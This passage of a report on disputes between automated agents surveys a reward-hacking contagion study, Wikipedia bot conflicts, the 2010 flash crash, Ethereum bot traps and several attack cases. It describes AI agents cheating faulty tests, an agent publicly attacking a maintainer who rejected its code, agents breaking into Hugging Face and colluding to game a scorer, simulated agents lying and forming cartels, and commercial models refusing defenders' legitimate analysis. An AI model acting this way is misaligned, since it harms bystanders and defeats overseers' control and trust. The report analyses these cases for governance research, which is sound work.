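An adjudicator that publishes its rulings tells other agents whom to avoid, but it may also show them what the offender did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this risk in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to complete a programming task with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating the test and told agents to report the problem if they could not complete the task.

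When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected did not fully prevent copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

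Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% copied it despite the same warning. In networks of 256 agents that started with one cheat, cheating reached 12% after three further rounds with warnings and 30% without them.

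These agents broke a rule about tests and did not attack one another, so the results do not prove that retaliation spreads in the same way. But something similar seems to have happened in the Hugging Face intrusion. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that an agent's reasoning cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. A marketplace could reduce the risk by publishing that an agent broke a rule without publishing the method. It would also do well to suspend a doubtful practice before ruling on it, since a wrong approval is hard to undo.

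### How much depends on the model

Vaid's results varied sharply between models. After seeing one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% of those that saw none. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But a model's good behavior in one setting may not extend to other settings or to related models. Vaid notes that in a different study, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

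Emergence World, the simulation that inspired Hyland-Wood's town, also produced very different societies from the same starting point. One developed stable government by discussion. The Grok world was extremely violent and lost all ten agents within four days, while the GPT-5-mini world lost all ten with little violence. Deaths are a poor measure of conflict there, because the agents seem to have died from running out of energy, not from crime. Each model had only one run, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large differences between runs with identical rules.

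Older models also escalated in simulated international crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play rival nations. All five models they tested escalated to some degree, often through arms races and in rare cases by using nuclear weapons. Much better models have since replaced those five, so the study is weak evidence about current agents.

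Training can make a model more or less aggressive towards rivals. Anderson describes a business simulation in which Claude agents lied, formed cartels, threatened competitors and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in running a business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because an agent that gives way too easily invites exploitation, but one trained to stand firm may also learn to bully.

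The experiments support the limited conclusion that agents can escalate when nobody intends harm, and that how far they go depends on the model, its training and its instructions. Newer Claude models ended their fights sooner than older ones, but some still used force before they negotiated. A principal can choose a model that tends to seek a truce, but not the model or instructions of the agent on the other side. One agent with instructions like Anchor's can cause most of the harm in an otherwise peaceful group.

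## Observation: disputes between bots on Wikipedia, stock exchanges and blockchains

Automated programs, usually called bots, have worked side by side for years on Wikipedia, stock exchanges and blockchains. Bots with different owners have damaged one another's work and finances without any researcher arranging it. Most follow fixed instructions and are much simpler than today's AI agents, but they leave detailed records.

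### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia's bots correct spelling, remove vandalism and repair links. A revert undoes another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) traced reverts among 1,549 bots in 13 language editions over roughly the encyclopedia's first ten years. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people 3 times.

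Bots make far more edits than people, and relative to their number of edits, people reverted one another about 40 times as often as bots did. But reverts between bots were more often mutual. On English Wikipedia, among pairs in which one had reverted the other, the reverts went both ways in 46% of bot pairs and 9% of human pairs. The bots' reverts typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues called these fights "sterile" and blamed the lack of formal coordination between the bots' owners.

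*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) examined what the bots were doing and found that most of these reverts were routine maintenance. For example, one page only forwarded readers to the main article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 somebody renamed the main article, and a bot called Xqbot updated the forwarding page. Seven months later somebody else restored the old name, and DarknessBot changed the forwarding page back. By the usual measure DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code to update forwarding pages after people renamed articles.

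Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 reverts between bots in seven editions, of which 95.8% were repairs of this kind or work on links between language editions. In about 94% of cases, the reverted bot never responded on the same page. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 46%, because Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair as mutual if each bot had reverted the other anywhere in the encyclopedia. Two bots that repair links on thousands of pages can easily meet that criterion without ever contesting the same page.

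Geiger and Halfaker identified about 3,400 reverts, 1.39% of those between bots in English articles, as part of real fights. Their method probably missed some because it relied on the notes that bots attach to their edits, and one faulty bot left notes about "rescuing" sources while deleting them. Both researchers had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. But they published their data and code, and even if every revert they could not clearly classify as harmless was part of a fight, fights would account for only 3.5% of reverts between bots across all seven editions.

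Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the conflict they had measured was over by the time they published. In 2013 a shared database called Wikidata took over the links between languages, so bots no longer had to maintain them separately on every page.

### How the real fights ended

One of the longest disputes between Wikipedia bots was over punctuation in links. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, wrote links in a needlessly long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This went on unnoticed from April 2010 to October 2012. The bots' owners did not disagree, and the problem ended when somebody raised it and a developer changed the code.

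A quicker dispute began in July 2016, when a bug caused CyberBot II to delete parts of references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT put them back and CyberBot II deleted them again. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times on one page in four days. After several Wikipedians complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

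Neither fight escalated, because each bot could only repeat the same edit. The agents in Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, invented new ways to obstruct one another. Wikipedia's older bots are therefore good evidence that incompatible instructions can produce a long conflict, but we can't infer much from them about how severe a conflict between AI agents would become.

Disputes took longer to settle when the owners disagreed too. Mathbot's lists also contained links that Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged, so other bots kept replacing those links. Mathbot's developer wanted an exception, and the other developers refused. Dozens of people joined the argument, which ran to 17,500 words over two months. They agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in its public lists and keep separate lists for the volunteers who needed the other links.

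English Wikipedia tries to prevent such disputes through its Bot Approvals Group, a volunteer committee that has existed in some form since 2004. A bot's owner must describe a specific task and get the group's approval before the bot may edit articles. If the owner later ignores complaints, the group can withdraw its approval. Any administrator can also block a malfunctioning bot at once, and the most contentious cases can go to the Arbitration Committee, which Geiger and Halfaker compare to a supreme court.

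Approval can also make a drastic action acceptable. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days, because it was removing links that Wikidata had made redundant. Its owner had applied to the Approvals Group, which agreed in two days, and had cleared the plan with other language editions. Without that permission, the same edits would have looked like an attack on the work of dozens of bot owners.

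The system depends on owners asking for approval first, and some AI agents have arrived without it. In early 2026 Wikipedia's editors blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist as an unapproved bot. On its blog the agent called the block fair but complained about how editors had questioned it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the I'm Being Censored Playbook*. One editor had also tried a "killswitch" meant to stop any agent that runs on Claude. That falls somewhere between a decoy and disabling the other side's agent on the ladder of self-help, and the editor used it even though administrators could block the account.

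Wikipedia editors disagreed over whether the existing bot rules cover AI agents (The Wikipedian, *TomWikiAssist*). In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said that OpenAI's agents had also tried to edit Wikipedia without the required disclosure and approval (Greig 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

### Cancelling trades after the crash of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges must handle automated programs that can lose money within seconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a trading firm ran a large computerised selling program when investors were already worried about European debt. According to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Schapiro (2010), *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, given to Congress, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 573 points in five minutes, then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. One stock that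 began and ended the day above $40 sold for a penny in between.

Two kinds of automatic order help to explain such prices. Many investors use stop-loss orders, which sell at whatever price is available once a share falls to a set level. Some professional traders had a duty to quote prices and met it by offering to buy at a penny, which they expected nobody to accept. When the better offers had gone, orders to sell went through at a penny. The seller lost almost the full value of the shares and the buyer got a windfall, though neither had meant to trade at that price.

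Exchange rules let officials cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning those at prices far from the prevailing one. As the markets closed that day, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. This cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but many more trades at badly depressed prices remained valid, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

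For a share that stood at $40 at 2:40, the cutoff was $16, so an investor who sold at $15.90 got the share back, while one who sold at $16.10 lost nearly $24.

Many traders complained to investigators that the exchanges had used an opaque process and cancelled only trades beyond the 60% line, according to the regulators' final report, quoted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). An investor's blog, Practical Stock Investing, objected that the decision came after the fact, and said people would naturally suspect the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, of cancelling mostly trades on which brokers had lost money. The blog offered no evidence and allowed that the suspicion might be wrong. But an adjudicator will find such suspicions hard to dispel if it draws the line after it knows who has won and lost.

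Uncertainty about cancellations can also make a crash worse. Suppose a trader buys the $40 share at $15 during the panic and sells it at $38 a few minutes later. If officials cancel only the purchase, he has sold a share he does not own and must buy another at about $40. A trader who fears this may not buy, even though the market needs buyers. The regulators' final report found that uncertainty about which trades would stand can make traders less willing to buy and sell. On 10 September 2010 the SEC approved more objective rules for cancelling trades. Hadfield and Weingast's point that private enforcement needs an unambiguous rule seems to apply to official enforcement too.

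### Pauses, and self-help between exchanges

Pauses can limit harm before anyone has to rule on a dispute. At 2:45:28 p.m. on May 6, 2010, the day of the crash, an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds in a major stock-index future, which is a contract on the later value of the index. The safeguard activates when the next trades would set off a cascade of stop-loss orders. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) reports that the price recovered after the pause. One recovery doesn't prove that the pause caused it, but the pause may have helped, and it interrupted trading for only five seconds.

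The pause did not apply to the stock market, where the Dow kept falling until 2:47. The 9% fall was too small to trigger a separate rule for stopping all share trading. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual shares, but other exchanges kept trading them. Some critics thought the slowdown made matters worse by sending orders to places with few buyers, while others thought it attracted buyers. Regulators and exchanges then began a trial of pauses for individual shares.

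American exchanges also have a procedure called "self-help". Regulation NMS, a federal rule, normally requires an exchange to respect better prices on other exchanges and, where necessary, send orders there. If another exchange repeatedly fails to answer within one second, the exchange waiting for the answer may declare self-help and ignore the slow exchange's prices. The law thus sets the condition under which one exchange may refuse to deal with another. Two exchanges declared self-help against a third, NYSE Arca, just before the crash, although Schapiro told Congress that NYSE Arca denied having any problem that justified it.

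Even this mild measure may have harmed bystanders. NYSE Arca was the main exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares. These funds made up about 70% of the securities in which the exchanges cancelled trades. Some people suspected that cutting off NYSE Arca had removed buyers when they were most needed. The preliminary findings described this as a possibility to investigate, since the funds' prices could have fallen for other reasons.

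### Traps for trading bots

A blockchain such as Ethereum has no official who can pause the market or cancel a trade. Transactions usually wait in a public queue until a computer called a validator adds them to the shared ledger in a batch called a block. Bots watch the queue for chances to profit. In a sandwich attack, a bot spots a pending token purchase, buys first to push up the price, and sells right after the victim buys. If the bot raises the price from $1.00 to $1.02, the victim gets about 2% fewer tokens for the same money.

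Because these bots react predictably, other programmers can set traps for them. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) links to a report that one bot, JaredFromSubway.eth, lost $7.5 million to a "honeypot", or baited trap. A decoy is a defence on the ladder of self-help, but here the person who sets it is seeking profit.

Bot owners have mostly relied on technical countermeasures, such as simulating a trade before sending it or submitting it through a private channel, because they had few alternatives. Nobody can easily reverse a completed trade, the attacker may be known only as an anonymous account, and blockchain arbitration services require an agreement that an attacker has no reason to sign. An owner who sued would also have to explain how his bot made its money.

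### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who ran validators on Ethereum, took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. They first placed orders that looked easy to exploit. The bots responded by buying large amounts of little-traded tokens, expecting to sell them moments later at a profit.

Validators commonly use MEV-Boost, software in which an intermediary, the relay, hides a block's contents until the validator has signed for it. A bug let the brothers see the contents in time to substitute their own block. Pearl (2026), in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*, writes that they had found a way to "sandwich the sandwichers". In the new block the bots' purchases still went through, but the brothers sold their own tokens before the bots could sell, leaving the bots with nearly worthless tokens.

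Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and related conspiracies. The brothers replied that this was legitimate trading in a market with no rule against it. Their supporters often go further and argue that "code is law", meaning that whatever the software permits is allowed. On that view, the only penalties are those in the code. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks, Ethereum takes part of its deposit, which was then worth roughly $60,000, but that would not deter someone who expected to gain $25 million. Another problem with the argument is that it implies no hack is wrongful, since every successful hack uses something the software permitted.

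Lawyers chose unusually well-educated jurors to cope with the technical evidence, but the jury could not agree, and the case ended in a mistrial in November 2025. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, so they will not face a second trial. Wire fraud requires a lie that matters to the victim, and she found that prosecutors had not proved one. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the brothers put false data in the block header they signed, but that this did not affect how the relay behaved.

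Clarke called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she noted the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did. Crypto lawyers welcomed the ruling. One of them, Peter Van Valkenburgh, had worried that a conviction would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators".

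The ruling is narrower than "code is law". Clarke said that she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some other crime. Toon's list of the charges does not include computer hacking, so the case did not test the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Other judges are free to disagree with her. But bot owners now have less reason to expect fraud law to protect them, especially since an earlier case against Avraham Eisenberg over a cryptocurrency exploit collapsed on similar grounds in 2025. Only one person came forward as a victim of the Peraire-Buenos, although prosecutors said that the money had belonged to three trading operations.

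### Comparing the three

| | Wikipedia (English) | US stock exchanges | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Approvals Group in advance, then administrators and open discussion | Exchanges and FINRA, under rules the SEC approves | Nobody routinely, and a criminal court in one case |
| How fast | Two days to approve Addbot, and four days to two and a half years to end the bot fights above | Automatic pauses within seconds, and cancellations the same day | Three and a half years from the trade to the acquittal |
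| Power to enforce | Block the bot and undo its edits | Stop trading and cancel trades | Punishment after a conviction, but no official who can undo a trade |
| Fighting that remains | About 1.4% of reverts between bots in articles up to 2017 | No comparable count | No comparable count, but single losses of $7.5 million and $25 million |

Wikipedia could be slow to settle disputes between bots because delay did little harm. The dispute between Mathbot and FrescoBot lasted two and a half years, but it was over code that displayed the same link to readers. In the manufacturer's calculation, *H*, the loss while waiting for a ruling, would have been close to zero. A stock exchange can lose its buyers in minutes, so it needs an automatic pause first and a human decision on the trades afterwards. A marketplace for AI agents could do the same by freezing a disputed transaction within seconds and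 ruling on it later that day.

The place with the least adjudication had the most predatory behaviour, but this does not show that adjudication keeps bots peaceful, because the three places differ in too many other ways. Taha Yasseri, who worked with Tsvetkova, points out in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that Wikipedia's bots do not compete and all aim to improve the encyclopedia. Trading bots compete for money. Wikipedia and the exchanges also know who is responsible for an approved bot or a trade, whereas an Ethereum account can be anonymous. Any of these differences might matter more than adjudication. Cause could also run the other way, because people who already share a goal will find it easier to agree on a judge.

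Changes over time within one place make a better comparison, though Wikipedia's are hard to interpret. The median time before one bot reverted another's edit in English articles rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 in 2016, which suggests fewer rapid exchanges. Geiger and Halfaker think stronger approval rules may be part of the reason. But the switch to Wikidata in the same period could also have raised the median, because bots like Addbot then removed links that other bots had added years before.

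## Case reports: what victims of automated attacks did

The bots on Wikipedia and the stock exchanges left records of thousands of small disputes. Serious attacks are rarer, but the people involved often publish what they knew at each stage and how they responded. The earliest cases involve programmers who tried automated self-help more than twenty years ago, before today's AI agents existed.

### A worm to remove a worm

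On 11 August 2003, Blaster, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help), began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It made many computers restart repeatedly and carried instructions to flood Microsoft's update website with traffic. Microsoft had published a fix in July, but many owners had not installed it.

A week later somebody released a second worm, Welchia, to clean up after the first. It entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machines. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

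The Welchia worm entered computers that were vulnerable to an earlier worm, Blaster, and tried to remove Blaster and install the patch against it. Welchia's author could do this without knowing who had written Blaster. The computers' owners were victims of Blaster or likely to become victims, but none of them had agreed to the intervention. To find vulnerable computers, Welchia sent test signals to so many addresses that the traffic overwhelmed some networks. Air Canada's check-in system failed, and the US Navy and Marine Corps lost much of the capacity of their shared network. In September 2003, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours.

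The outbreak faded as owners installed the patch and removed both worms. An American court sent a teenager to prison for 18 months for releasing a modified version of Blaster, but nobody has publicly identified Welchia's author.

This damage came from the volume of Welchia's traffic and from its acting on other people's systems without asking. Better attribution would not have prevented it, because Welchia generally found the machines it targeted and applied the correct repair. An AI agent that repaired other firms' computers uninvited could cause similar damage, especially if thousands of copies did it at once.

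### Blue Security and the spammers

Blue Security, an Israeli company, offered a free program that answered spam automatically. About half a million people had joined by 2006. Spammers usually hid behind hijacked computers, so the company looked for the shop that the spam advertised and asked it to stop. If the shop refused, the members' computers filled in its online forms with complaints, one for each spam message the members had received.

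Blue Security considered its response proportionate because a shop got one complaint for each message it sent. Critics called it a flood attack, because a shop that had mailed every member could receive hundreds of thousands of complaints. They also worried that a spammer could advertise an innocent shop to get it flooded. The company said its staff checked each target first.

Blue Security also gave spammers a tool for removing members' addresses from their mailing lists, and said several of the largest spammers had started using it. But a spammer could identify members by comparing his list before and after using the tool. In early May 2006, members began to receive threats of more spam if they did not leave. Attackers then flooded Blue Security's website.

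Blue Security redirected its web address to a blog hosted by Six Apart. The attack traffic followed and knocked many other Six Apart customers' blogs offline for hours. The attackers also hit companies that handled Blue Security's domain names. About two weeks after the threats began, Blue Security shut down its service. Its chief executive, Eran Reshef, said that continuing would lead to a wider conflict that the company had no authority to start.

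In terms of the manufacturer's calculation, Blue Security badly underestimated *R*, the expected loss from retaliation. It kept its response at parity, but the spammer had no reason to do the same, and his hijacked computers outmatched half a million volunteers. Blue Security was partly to blame for the bystanders' losses, because it had directed the traffic to a host that served many other people.

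### A court order that cut off the wrong people

In 2014 Microsoft instead went to court to stop two families of malicious software, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, which let criminals control other people's computers. Many of the infected machines found their controllers through No-IP, an American service that gives a fixed name to a computer whose internet address keeps changing. Most No-IP customers used it for ordinary purposes, such as watching a home security camera from work.

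Microsoft traced the software to two men in Kuwait and Algeria and accused No-IP of doing too little to stop the abuse. A federal court in Nevada granted an order without first hearing from No-IP, and on 30 June Microsoft took control of more than twenty of the company's domains. Microsoft meant to block about 18,000 harmful names and let everything else through, but its servers could not handle the traffic. No-IP said about 4 million names stopped working, which would mean fewer than one in 200 of those affected was on Microsoft's list.

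Microsoft blamed a technical error and soon returned the domains. The two companies reached a settlement on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly taken part in the crimes, and said publicly that it regretted the inconvenience to customers.

The judge had therefore approved an action that harmed bystanders on a larger scale than many private counterstrikes could. Hearing from No-IP as well as Microsoft might have prevented that harm. No-IP said that Microsoft had never contacted it and that it would have blocked the harmful names if asked. Microsoft had a reason for secrecy, since a warning could have reached the criminals, but it would have needed to warn only No-IP.

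The order did make the mistake easier to correct. No-IP knew who had taken its domains and which court to go to, and it got them back within days. Air Canada had no way to seek a remedy from Welchia's author.

### An agent attacks a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The maintainers had reserved that task for people learning to contribute, and they required a human to take responsibility for any AI-written code.

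The agent researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and of protecting his own position. The harm to his reputation spread when the news site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article that attributed to him quotations an AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article.

Shambaugh could see which account had attacked him but not who was behind it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no single company could look up the operator. Shambaugh answered the agent politely and published his own version of events. The agent apologised in a second post. Some days later the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously, described the agent as a social experiment, and denied ordering the attack. But the operator had given the agent written instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

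In this case, the agent used self-help. It retaliated against Shambaugh, a maintainer, for a decision he had made about its code under the project's rules. His restraint may have helped end the quarrel, but one case can't show that, and the publicity may have mattered more. He also had little to retaliate against. GitHub, the platform that hosted the code, could easily have disabled the account, but that would not have identified the operator or prevented a new account.

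### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious case so far began in July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, stole credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents got much further into its systems than they needed to, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets, and the company found no tampering with its public models.

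Hugging Face revealed the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had recognised that the intruder was an autonomous agent system but did not know which model powered it or who ran it. Although no human had ordered the attack, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought that people had started it. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that he said the company had caught the attack before "the initiating humans were put in the loop".

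OpenAI also did not know at first that it was the source of the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to investigate some of the company's own agents, which were taking a test of hacking ability. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the source.

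Each company held part of the evidence, and they identified the source by sharing what they had. Hugging Face might have identified it alone from the server name, but probably not as quickly. OpenAI could have acted much earlier. On 27 June, before the intrusion, its staff followed up an alert and found agents misusing an internal service during the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

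### Defence, and the tools that refused

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced stolen credentials. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement. The other measures were defensive, and the company needed nobody's permission to take them.

Hugging Face did need a capable AI model to analyze so many actions quickly, which meant giving the model large amounts of genuine attack code. Commercial models blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of days.

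Even defensive self-help can therefore depend on a supplier's consent. Delangue argues that defenders need open models for this reason. His company hosts open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the refusals did hamper the defenders. Attackers can use open models too, which weakens the case for relying on them alone. Another remedy is for suppliers to vet defenders before an emergency. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams only after the intrusion.

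Part of Hugging Face's response may have gone beyond its own systems. The agents had worked through a machine that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a passage in which the company calls this a "counter-intervention". This was ordinary cooperation if the machine's owner handed over the logs. But if Hugging Face went in without consent, it did something American law generally forbids, though apparently to gather evidence and stop the intrusion, not to punish anyone.

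### What a counterstrike would have hit

If Hugging Face had instead disabled the attacking machines and accounts it could see before 20 July, it would mostly have affected people who had done nothing worse than leave something unsecured.

| What the agents used | Whose it was | Likely effect of disabling or wiping it |
|---|---|---|
| A container, or isolated workspace, that served as the launchpad | A customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company | Interrupt the attack for a time, shut down the customer's application, and perhaps destroy the agents' logs |
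| A storage account | A user of a firm that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Remove the agents' files, including the credentials that helped to identify OpenAI |
| Accounts with leaked credentials | Hugging Face's own users | Lock out customers, when replacing the credentials would do |
| Sites for sharing text, taking screenshots and testing web requests | The public services' operators | Cut off everyone else who used them |

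None of these strikes would have reached OpenAI. Two of them could have made OpenAI harder to find, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs on the launchpad, and OpenAI recognised its own part in the attack from files in the storage account. A mistaken counterstrike can therefore destroy evidence as well as harm an innocent owner.

A counterstrike between 11 and 13 July might still have limited the damage, but the agents moved among many short-lived workspaces, so they could probably have found another route. The intrusion was over after 13 July, and any counterstrike after that could only have been retaliation.

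Striking OpenAI itself would have achieved little more. OpenAI's agents were also attacking the company's own systems, and on 19 July they gained full control of one of its research clusters. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all work with the model that was mainly responsible. If Hugging Face had known whom to call, a phone call would have helped it more than a counterstrike.

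A wrong guess could also have been dangerous. Schneier observed that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, and for five days the public could not rule out that it had.

The threat of retaliation could not have deterred this attack either, since nobody at OpenAI had decided to launch it. People did decide on 27 June to let a test continue, and they might have decided differently if they had expected to pay for the consequences. That is an argument for liability rather than a right to retaliate.

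### A bill instead of a lawsuit

Hugging Face made its demands publicly and did not take its claim to court. In late July Delangue demanded that OpenAI release the full records of what its agents had done and provide $100 million worth of computing power. The computing power was for Hugging Face's community to build cyber defences, so the sum was not an estimate of the company's losses.

When The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, OpenAI had agreed to neither demand. According to the article, the amount OpenAI owed depended partly on how one described the event. Delangue called it the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, which would justify an unprecedented response. Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test, in which case one company had made a mistake and might owe only an apology. No one had the authority to decide which description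 was right, and nothing obliged OpenAI to pay.

The demand for records had more success. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published a separate one. For that report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

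Wijk and colleagues found from the records that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept their cheating. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Many agents already had the correct answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

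The agents also had disputes among themselves. One complained that another was blocking its work with constant updates and had ignored requests to pause. The agents developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and at one point an agent asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy data, and they waited. They could not enforce the signals, so the signals worked only when the other agents chose to respect them. This cooperation was bad for Hugging Face, because agents that settled their disputes could attack it more effectively.

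No adjudicator oversaw this fact-finding, and the party at fault controlled much of it. OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators could examine, limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote, and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. A court could have ordered OpenAI to produce its records, but that would probably have taken more than six weeks.

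### Outsiders go to court

OpenAI also punished itself to some extent. It paused major training runs for two weeks (Lazarus, 2026, *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath*) and tightened the isolation of its tests. Members of a US Senate subcommittee sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, letters asking for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Such letters can embarrass a company but have no power to settle what it owes anyone.

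The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that the agents had not attacked. On 29 September it sued OpenAI in a California state court, seeking an order forbidding the company and the agents it builds from accessing computers without authorisation. It did not seek damages. An OpenAI spokesperson called the case "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

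LASST first has to show that it has standing to sue. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST argues that it had to divert its own staff and money to deal with the hack. If the court rejects that argument and the victim prefers to negotiate, there could be nobody able to bring the claim, even though others, including Modal's customer, also had an interest in it.

The next difficulty is proving knowledge. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the complaint alleges OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that its staff caused this knowingly or through wilful blindness. OpenAI's August publications help with the first allegation, because one agent had written in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and still saw the goal as a reason to go on. The second is harder to prove, because staff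 who missed a warning may have been careless without being wilfully blind. A recent California law prevents OpenAI from using the defence that the AI acted on its own, but LASST must still prove its case.

An injunction would protect future victims more than past ones. It would also be an unusual order to obey, since OpenAI had not intended the break-in and a ban on hacking does not specify how to prevent another. In practice, it might make OpenAI answer to a judge the next time its staff receive an alert like the one of 27 June.

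### Why these cases prove little on their own

Five cases are a small sample, and they were recorded because they were dramatic. An agent that floods a customer for ten minutes until a filter stops it rarely makes the news, so successful blocking is probably undercounted. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of troublesome behaviour by AI agents, some of which may have ended in private agreements or in counterstrikes that nobody has admitted.

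Most of these accounts also come from the participants themselves. Nobody outside Blue Security could easily check how many spammers had given in, and the operator of the matplotlib agent remains anonymous. In the Hugging Face case, both companies had products and reputations to protect, and even their honest early accounts got the agents' motive wrong.

There is also no matching victim who faced the same attack and responded differently. Restraint worked out reasonably well for Hugging Face, but the company responsible came forward within days, could switch off its agents, and wanted to keep working with Hugging Face. Blue Security got no such cooperation from the spammers who drove it out of business.

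## The record of courts, arbitrators and platforms: can they handle the load?

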